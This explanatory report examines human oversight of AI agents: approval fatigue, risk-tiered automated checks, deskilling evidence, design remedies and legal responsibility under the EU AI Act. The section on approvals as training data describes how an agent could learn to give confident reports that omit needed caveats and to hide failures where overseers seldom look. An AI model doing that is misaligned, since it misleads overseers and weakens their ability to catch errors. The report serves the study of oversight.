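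The decline fits Turan's argument, but Turan's reviewer starts out perfectly reliable, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. If real users behaved like these testers, reducing the number of requests alone would raise the catch rate to 17% at best. To catch more, users would also need a reason to read the requests and enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous command.

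Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. The testers who clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful to begin with. Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and small teams, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

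### Capping the load and sorting requests by risk

The problem extends beyond coding. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways that groups of AI agents can fail. For example, human overseers can become overloaded too quickly to intervene. One response is to cap the number of decisions each overseer makes.

The payment company could base the cap on how long a proper review takes. If a change to the payout service needs ten minutes and an engineer can spend six hours a day on reviews, the cap is 36 changes a day. A team that produces 300 such changes a day would need nine reviewers. If it has only one, it has to produce fewer changes or find another way to check most of them. Once the engineer reaches the cap, the remaining changes must wait. If a system approved them automatically, they would still go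 unreviewed, but the problem would no longer show up in the approval log.

Overseers can evade a cap on the number of approvals by combining ten changes into one approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some grouping, because a person can judge related actions better together than one at a time. A cap on review hours, or on the total amount of work awaiting review, would allow this without rewarding people for making very large groups. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks and dividing long or high-stakes tasks among several people, so that one exhausted person does not make all the last decisions of the day.

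Sorting requests by risk leaves the overseer more time for decisions that need judgement. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and access to outside services, goes to an automated check, which blocks actions it classifies as risky. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

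The payment company could use a similar scheme but send the highest tier to an engineer:

- The agent can read code, search documentation and run tests without asking.
- It can change the website's colours or wording if the automatic checks pass and someone can easily reverse the change.
- An engineer must approve any change to how the service sends, repeats or records payments.

The company should sort changes by the damage they could do, not by their size. Moving the idempotency key from the request's body to its header might alter one line, and a scheme that sent only large changes to an engineer would miss it. Some changes will also end up in the wrong tier for unexpected reasons, so an engineer should regularly review a random sample from the lower tiers. If the sample contains changes that affect payments, the sorting rules need correcting.

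### When approvals become training data

Careless approvals can also affect the AI system. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how often users accept or reject their work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, tired overseers could gradually teach a system to produce work that is easy to approve.

Suppose an agent can describe the same payment code change in two ways. It can report that the tests pass but that they used a mock, so nobody knows whether the live provider will accept the key. Or it can report that the change is complete and all tests pass. An alert engineer would find the first report more useful, but it raises a question that takes time to answer. If tired engineers approve 85% of reports of the first kind and 97% of the second, training on approvals will favour the confident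 version, even though it leaves out information the overseer needs.

The next version of the agent would then produce more confidently worded reports that are easier to skim, giving overseers fewer reasons to stop. Approval rates would rise, and the developer might take this as progress. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval in the hope of getting sound work but overseers approve work that isn't sound. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model might also learn which failures overseers are likely to notice, and hide problems where people rarely look.

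The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown the whole cycle in a deployed agent. The best support is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily, which suggests approval can reward the wrong qualities. The size of the effect would depend on how much weight a developer gives approvals compared with other signals, such as whether the code later fails.

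A developer can reduce the risk by checking a sample of approvals before using them for training. If independent reviewers find serious errors in 9% of approved outputs, approval is a poor label for good work. The developer could also give more weight to later results, such as failed payments or changes that someone had to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire, for instance whether its summaries become shorter or more confident late in long sessions.

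### The costs of watching overseers

Measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could collect review times to detect fatigue and later use them to judge performance. Staff who expect this may avoid asking questions that make them look slow or ignorant. The records would then be much less useful for identifying who needs help.

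The measures are also easy to game. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If managers require every review to last at least two minutes, an engineer can leave a change open for that long without reading it. If they count comments, reviewers can write "looks good" on every file or have an AI write longer comments.

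A rejection quota does direct harm. Suppose managers decide that a 99% approval rate looks careless and require overseers to reject at least 5% of outputs. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs contain serious errors, even a perfect overseer must reject at least 40 sound ones to meet the quota. A passive approver can meet it by rejecting every twentieth output without reading any.

Companies can limit these problems by not attaching rewards or penalties to the figures. They can also report results for teams instead of individuals where possible, tell staff what they record and why, and delete detailed records after a fixed period. When review times fall sharply, a manager can first ask whether the workload has grown or the work has become simpler. If neither explains the change, an unaided check or a few seeded errors will give better evidence than more monitoring.

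## What erodes an overseer's understanding and what preserves it

Suppose an unaided check shows that an engineer cannot explain how a lost reply could make the payment service pay someone twice. The engineer may have forgotten this, or may never have learned it because an AI agent has written every change since they joined. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a paper about doctors, distinguishes losing a skill (deskilling) from never acquiring it (never-skilling).

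Lin and colleagues claim that understanding deteriorates whenever conditions suppress active reasoning, and they attribute this to how the work is organised rather than to workers' laziness. The claim covers both kinds of engineer, but the evidence about learning is considerably better than the evidence about forgetting.

### Learning a new tool with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All used Python every week, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked.

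Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find faults in code, say what a piece of code did, and explain the library's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, since people can easily look up syntax. The quiz therefore comes close to testing what an overseer of AI-written code needs to know.

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the programmers who used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on tasks that took the others about 25 minutes, but chance could easily explain that difference. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the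 second task, so the comparison may understate the time AI saved.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for participants with AI, and many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned to debug by fixing these errors on their own. If so, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some of the practice an overseer needs.

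From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
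| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people who had no AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These results are weak grounds for telling staff to work like the people in the top row, because there were only two of them and they chose their own way of working. People who ask good questions may already be better programmers, or more curious. Anthropic says the comparison does not establish that one way of working caused better learning than another.

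Still, the table gives a manager a reason to look beyond the finished code. The people in the first and fourth rows both let the AI write it and differed only in the questions they asked afterward. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it but made no notable difference to quiz scores, so effort seems to help only when it goes into understanding.

The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came immediately afterward, so the results don't measure what people would remember months later. The experiment also used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they require even less of the user, but they did not test this.

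Other studies also suggest that AI use can weaken unaided skill, but they don't settle the cause. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted scores overstated what they could do alone. But they had chosen to ask, perhaps because they found the puzzles harder. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while one practises with the AI and the other lets it replace practice. Supervised contests without AI appear to reveal the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI raises performance immediately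 but leaves later unaided ability flat or lower, depending on how people use it. It does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Losing a skill that people already had

To find out whether experts lose a skill, researchers have to measure it before and after the experts start using AI. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

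In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, Healthcare in Europe reported.

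The finding calls for more caution because the study looked back at existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it. Something else may have changed over the same period, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but no such adjustment can cover everything. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers but would be expected if some of those centres had had an unusually good few months beforehand.

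Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept the skill but searched less actively because they were used to waiting for the AI's marks. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter about the study, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. A doctor with that habit might recover quickly after a reminder, but one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma would need retraining.

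Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. That is a fair point about the job as a whole, but it doesn't help a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses on a day without AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real.

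Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since reported a prospective trial in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Mori also worked on the earlier study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

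| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors (over 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. AI had helped these doctors while it was on, but they apparently learned little from it that lasted.

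The Norwegian results make a large and general loss of skill less likely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. The trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and the less experienced doctors gained practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Some of these less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Large polyps are also easier to see than small adenomas, so doctors could have become worse at finding small adenomas without affecting the result.

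By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

On present evidence, a company has more reason to worry about engineers who learn a system through AI than about engineers who already knew it well. The colonoscopy evidence is an imperfect guide to engineers who already knew the system, because finding a polyp is mainly a visual task. None of these studies measured whether experts lose the ability to reconstruct the reasons behind a decision.

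### Stating one's own view first

Lin and colleagues propose four ways of designing AI tools so that people keep thinking, and Mitchell and colleagues offer a longer, overlapping list. In the remedy that comes earliest in the work, which Lin and colleagues propose, the tool asks the overseer to state briefly the goal, the constraints and the main assumptions before seeing the AI's answer. At the payment company, an engineer might have to write down where the provider expects the key, and what should happen if a reply is lost, before opening the agent's change.

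This is meant to protect reconstruction, because the engineer has to rebuild part of the reasoning each time. It should also help with verification by giving the engineer something to compare with the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues add that it guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record for later review. A milder version lets people decide whether and when to see the AI's answer.

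Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing because they make people think for themselves before or while they see an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI. It was the best-supported remedy on the list until a trial with doctors did not find a benefit.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

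Schlicker and colleagues told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

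Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first made no difference overall, but in the last block those who had judged first scored 52%, while those who had seen the AI first scored 65%. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so 52% is close to chance.

The trial gives no support for judging first as a remedy, but the reversal in the last block could be chance, so we can't conclude that judging first does harm. Each person classified only ten recordings in that block, and scores varied widely. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first to about 2 points in favour of judging first.

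Among people who judged first, unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, but final answers did. This means that people abandoned right answers for wrong ones more often than the reverse. They also became less confident in their own judgement, although it was as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

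So a person can do the thinking and still defer to the AI. When an overseer has the necessary understanding but defers anyway, writing down a view first may achieve little unless abandoning that view triggers a further step. The payment company could require a reason for every change of mind, or send the case to a colleague. Neither Buçinca's experiment nor the heart-sound trial shows whether that would work.

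The trial also measured only whether people caught errors that day, not whether months of judging first would preserve their skills, which is the remedy's other purpose. Schlicker and colleagues think it might, though it would take extra time. That is plausible given how much better people learned in Shen and Tamkin's experiment when they worked things out, but nobody has run a trial long enough to confirm it.

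### Structured checks during the review

Once the answer is on the screen, the next remedy is to give the overseer specific things to test. Lin and colleagues suggest prompts that point to possible contradictions, checks of conditions that must always hold, and short questions about what would happen if a fact were different. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the overseer, at high-stakes moments, which assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. For some decisions, they would also have the system offer several options, so that the overseer has to choose rather than simply accept.

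All of this is aimed at verification. An engineer who is told only to review carefully still has to think of the right test, and many participants in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to do so. A question such as "Has anyone sent this request to the live provider?" identifies the test. But somebody has to know which question to ask, and a list based on past failures will miss new kinds of failure.

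In the browser-agent studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a checklist seemed to help in one comparison but not in another, where its green ticks may have made people overconfident. A safer checklist would leave each box empty until the overseer had found the evidence for it. Dissanayake's participants caught far more silent defects after seeing how they had done in the first round, so a company that adds prompts should probably also tell reviewers what they missed.

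### Working without AI from time to time

Overseers need some practice outside the review. Lin and colleagues propose that they occasionally walk through a piece of work unaided, finish a partial solution or explain a decision under a time limit. Mitchell and colleagues go further and want people to regularly do the underlying job without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without assistance. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend the same for doctors, either in routine work or on a simulator, and want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately.

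The purpose is to preserve reconstruction, much as Bainbridge hoped to do by letting plant operators take manual control for part of each shift. At the payment company, an engineer might spend one morning a month tracing an old incident by hand. They would have to explain how the fault led to a missing payment, but they would not have to write the fix, since the threshold does not require full programming skill.

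Unaided work also exposes people to errors, which seems to be how Shen and Tamkin's participants learned to debug. But doing some of the work without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors apparently used AI for only some colonoscopies, and their detection rate fell in the ones they performed without it. Practice may protect skills only when it includes feedback, such as a second doctor pointing out missed adenomas. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors who had planned practice sessions with doctors who did not, so no one can yet say how many hours of practice would be enough.

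The company also has to decide whose practice to prioritize. An engineer who learned the service before the company adopted agents may need only an occasional refresher. Someone who has only approved an agent's changes still has to learn the service, and one morning a month is unlikely to be enough.

### Showing what evidence is missing

Boundary awareness depends partly on what the system displays. Lin and colleagues want missing evidence to lead to escalation instead of a confident answer. For example, an agent that has tested a payment change only against a mock would say so at the top of its report, and the approval button would stay inactive until an engineer arranged a live test or passed the decision on. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related approach called seamful design, which makes a system's gaps and limits visible.

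This seems to take the least effort of the four remedies, because the overseer does not have to discover the gap. It works only for gaps that the system can detect. An agent that has misread the provider's documentation will not list its misreading as missing evidence, and an overseer who gets used to these warnings may take their absence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

People may also fail to use a visible signal. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the picture on the screen did not match the sound in the headphones, and most participants still failed to overrule the AI reliably. The mismatch was subtler than a written warning, and nobody had told them what it would mean. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators but did not test any. They also argue that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions themselves, since they can compare thousands of cases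 while a doctor sees one patient at a time.

### How remedies turn into box-ticking

Each of these remedies takes longer than clicking "approve". Lin and colleagues expect many people to meet the requirement with as little effort as possible, and call this a rational response to a workplace that rewards speed. They list six ways people might do this, which the examples here apply to the payment company.

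| Failure | What it might look like | What Lin and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Ritualisation | Engineers paste "checked retries and edge cases" into every form | Ask questions specific to the case, and only some of the time |
| Too much friction | Engineers route changes around the system to avoid the questions | Ask only when the work is new, uncertain or high-stakes |
| Explanation theatre | The agent gives a persuasive reason for its change, and the engineer stops looking | Show assumptions, gaps in the evidence and cases where the change would fail |
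| Mismatched incentives | Managers praise whoever clears the queue fastest | Count time spent on reconstruction and escalation in a person's favour |
| Miscalibrated cues | A green tick suggests that the live provider has accepted the request | Display uncertainty, and prompt a check when a cue looks too confident |
| One size fits all | A new recruit and the service's designer get the same questions | Match the support to the person's expertise and change it as they improve |

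An example shows why the second failure is likely. Suppose an engineer reviews 36 changes in six hours, and a form adds two minutes to each. The forms take 72 minutes, or a fifth of that time. If six of the changes affect how payments work, and the company requires the form only for those, the forms take 12 minutes. The company then depends on its sorting rules to identify those six.

Coding experience may be a poor guide to how much support an overseer needs. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of coding experience. A senior engineer may therefore need as much help as a new recruit when the library or the provider is new to both.

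Better prompts cannot fix the incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets for output volume and making sure that the person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval. They also report early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Software vendors competing for users will be tempted to make such features easy to switch off, so employers may have to insist on them. Breaks, rotations and seeded errors still work when the overseer is tired, because they don't depend on the overseer's effort at the moment of approval.

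### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects on thinking are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, a company that redesigns its work around today's findings is preparing for a temporary problem.

Some evidence supports this view. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. About 37% described work they couldn't do before, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and people who can produce more with AI may overestimate what they have learned. But the better scores of participants who asked questions in Shen and Tamkin's study suggest that AI need not prevent learning.

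The best of Mitchell and colleagues' three replies is that the comparison with search engines fails because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. A user who trusts a poor search result can usually try another, but may not be able to undo a deletion they authorised.

They also cite people's accounts of losing concentration and a brain-recording study of essay writing. That study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model. This reply is much less convincing. The study was small and has drawn criticism, and weaker connectivity during writing does not show that a person would be unable to find a mistake in the essay. It may only show that they were doing less of the work.

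Their remaining reply is that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. Agents are changing quickly, but that also weakens the case for relying on older experiments, including those that found harm. The heart-sound trial gives a better reason to doubt that people will adapt. People can adapt to a system's faults only if they notice them, and most participants did not notice when the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. An overseer who learns about mistakes only when a customer complains will adapt slowly, if at all.

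### How often to retest

Lin and colleagues call oversight a perishable skill and recommend light, periodic checks, but they don't say how often. The experiments don't establish an interval either. Shen and Tamkin measured learning within an hour, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting findings on whether skill declines. A yearly test, like the operating test for nuclear operators, is a reasonable starting point, but that interval is a convention from another industry.

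A company can do better by measuring its own staff. Suppose its engineers average 88% on an unaided check and 82% on an equally hard one three months later, a loss of 2 points a month. With a pass mark of 75%, and if the decline continues in a straight line, the average engineer would reach the pass mark after

(88 − 75) / 2 = 6.5 months.

An engineer who started at 80% would reach it after only two and a half months, so the company should base the testing interval on its weaker engineers or test them more often than the rest. It should estimate the decline from the whole department's scores, because luck can easily move one person's score on a short test by six points.

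The interval between tests should also depend on what could go wrong in the meantime. An engineer who falls below the threshold at a random moment between two tests will keep approving work for half the interval on average. At 36 approvals a day and 20 working days a month, that is about 4,320 approvals with a yearly test and about 1,080 with a quarterly one. This may be tolerable for the website's colours but not for payments.

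Some events should trigger a test outside the regular schedule. The results with Trio suggest that understanding can be poor from the first day with a new tool, so the company should test engineers soon after it changes its payment provider or adopts an unfamiliar library. It should also test engineers after they miss a seeded error. A major upgrade of the agent is another good reason to test, because the model by Huang and colleagues shows how reviewers might change their habits when the AI improves.

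Someone should supervise these tests. About 35% of participants in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study and 25% in the second used AI when the rules forbade it, even though the second included explicit warnings. The company also needs to test each engineer before they start approving the agent's work. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether an engineer who later does poorly has forgotten how the service works or never knew.

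## Assigning responsibility when the threshold cannot be met

An engineer who fails an unaided check can study the service and try again, but this doesn't help if the job leaves no time to use what they learn, or if nobody could learn enough to check the work. Lin and colleagues argue that organisations should not make people formally responsible for AI-assisted results they cannot verify or contest. An organisation can instead redesign how the person works with the AI, change the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who is able to take it on.

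### One loan officer, three responses

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve or refuse loan applications. A loan officer has to confirm 140 recommendations in a seven-hour day, or one every three minutes. One applicant works at a seaside hotel and earns most of their income in summer. The AI treats the low winter pay as a loss of income and recommends refusal, and the officer confirms it. A later check, done without the AI, shows that the officer cannot tell from a file whether an applicant can afford a loan.

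The bank could redesign the work by limiting the AI to collecting documents and pointing out gaps. The officer would then decide whether the applicant's income covers the repayments. This is the only one of the three responses that tries to bring the officer above the threshold in their existing job, and every file would give them practice. But it is expensive. If a proper assessment takes 12 minutes, an officer can complete 35 a day, so the bank would need four officers instead of one. The bank would also have to teach them to assess loans.

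The bank could instead narrow the officer's role to checking that documents are genuine and complete. The AI could approve small, routine loans within fixed limits, while an experienced underwriter decides applications that involve large loans or irregular incomes, or that the AI recommends refusing. If 28 of the 140 applications fall into these groups and each takes 15 minutes, they fill one underwriter's day. This uses scarce expertise where mistakes cost most, but it depends on sorting the applications correctly.

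Lin and colleagues also suggest changing the role by adding a second review, but each reviewer may rely on the other. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs of people doing simulated flight tasks were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to report. The underwriter should therefore assess the file before seeing what the officer or the AI concluded.

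Finally, the bank could stop asking for the officer's signature and make its credit-risk team responsible for the AI's decisions. That team can test the system on thousands of past loans, change its settings or withdraw it. Testing at that scale can reveal an unfair pattern, such as refusing seasonal workers, that may be hard to see in one file. This is the best response when no individual could judge the cases well. It doesn't work if the team has no power over the system or doesn't understand it either, in which case the bank has to let the AI do less.

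The right choice depends on why the officer fell short. If the officer understands lending but has only three minutes per file, the review process needs a redesign. An officer who struggles only with unusual incomes may need a narrower role. Either change could take months. In the meantime, the bank should stop counting the officer's confirmation as a safeguard, much as a company would pause dependent releases after a failed comprehension audit.

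### Blame without control

If the bank changes nothing and the hotel worker complains, the officer is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the refusal and they had the authority to reject the recommendation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

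One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made the serious mistake of reducing the emergency cooling, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

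The engineer whom Amazon blamed for following advice from an outdated wiki may be a more recent example. Whether that was fair depends partly on whether the engineer could have known the wiki was out of date, and on who was supposed to maintain it.

Lin and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility be proportional to their ability to verify the work and intervene. If a job prevents its holder from doing either, accountability should move to those who designed the job. At the bank, those people would include the manager who set the target of 140 recommendations a day. They might also include the vendor, since Lin and colleagues want developers to specify what an overseer must be able to do and to disclose uses of the system that are likely to weaken that ability.

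The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a related rule for signatories that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies must define who is responsible for managing severe risks and give those people appropriate staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The code applies to risk management at the developer, not to a loan officer at a bank, but the same principle would have exposed the bank's mistake of giving the officer responsibility without the time or knowledge to exercise it.

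A person with little control over an AI system can still be responsible for the part they do control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. The driver could have watched the road and was responsible for not doing so, but had no control over the software or Uber's safety practices.

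A strictly proportional rule might also assign almost no blame to anyone if the officer, the manager and the vendor each understand too little to control the outcome. The tracing condition from the debate on autonomous weapons helps because it extends the search for responsibility to earlier decisions. The bank, for example, chose to use a system whose refusals it could not explain. It can also owe the hotel worker a new assessment or compensation even if no one has established which employee was at fault.

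### Accountability as a reason to check

An overseer who expects no blame may have less reason to check the AI's work carefully. Proportional responsibility could reward ignorance, since a loan officer who never learns to assess loans could always say that they couldn't have caught the mistake.

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Students in one experiment and commercial pilots in another did simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly. They also made fewer of the errors that automation causes, such as following a wrong instruction or missing a problem that the aid did not report.

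This comparison was between people who felt accountable and people who did not, and the first group may simply have been more conscientious. In a fuller report on the pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. The pilots' own sense of accountability mattered, whatever the experimenters had told them. An employer who tells staff they are accountable may still be unable to make them feel it.

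A later experiment supports the objection more strongly. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer such errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So accountability can improve checking, at least among students in a laboratory, but it matters what people are accountable for. A loan officer judged on the number of files completed has a reason to check less.

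None of these experiments shows that blame helps people who are unable to check. The pilots had other instruments to compare with the automated aid and knew how to read them. Fear of blame will not help an officer find the error if they cannot interpret a bank statement. They may refuse to decide, or protect themselves by following the AI every time, since a manager is less likely to criticise a mistake the AI also made.

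The bank can preserve the officer's motive to check by holding them accountable for what they are able to do. They can open the file, notice a missing document, and report that three minutes is too short. Lin and colleagues also say that users must verify, question and escalate as far as their job allows, and must report when the job asks for more than they can do. An officer who reports the problem has done their duty, and a manager who ignores the report becomes responsible for what follows. An officer who could have learned the work but refused the training remains responsible for that choice.

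### What Article 14 requires

The bank's system would fall under the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people loans as a high-risk use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not change whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so the bank cannot avoid this classification by adding a loan officer.

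Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

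| What overseers must be enabled to do | What this might mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it may misjudge seasonal incomes, and notice if refusals suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident recommendation can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 40 means a 40% risk of default or something else |
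| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Approve the hotel worker's loan despite the recommendation |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt automatic decisions without losing anyone's application |

The article doesn't specify how well an overseer must understand the system or how to test this, and it sets no catch rate or maximum workload. It also focuses on understanding the AI system rather than the task. A loan officer could learn all the system's published limitations and still be unable to judge whether an applicant can afford a loan. Article 26 of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't define "necessary".

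Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak requirement. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggested that knowing the danger does not stop developers from approving actions carelessly. A provider can warn users on every screen about overreliance, but it doesn't control the deployer's targets or staffing.

The Act requires more when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Separate verification matters, given how little a second person helped in the flight experiments.

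McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the human in the loop should be or how to enforce the requirement. That is somewhat unfair, since Article 26 describes the kind of person a deployer must choose. But neither article sets a pass mark that an employer could use.

### When Article 14 applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before the deadline. The regulation changed the dates but not the wording of Article 14.

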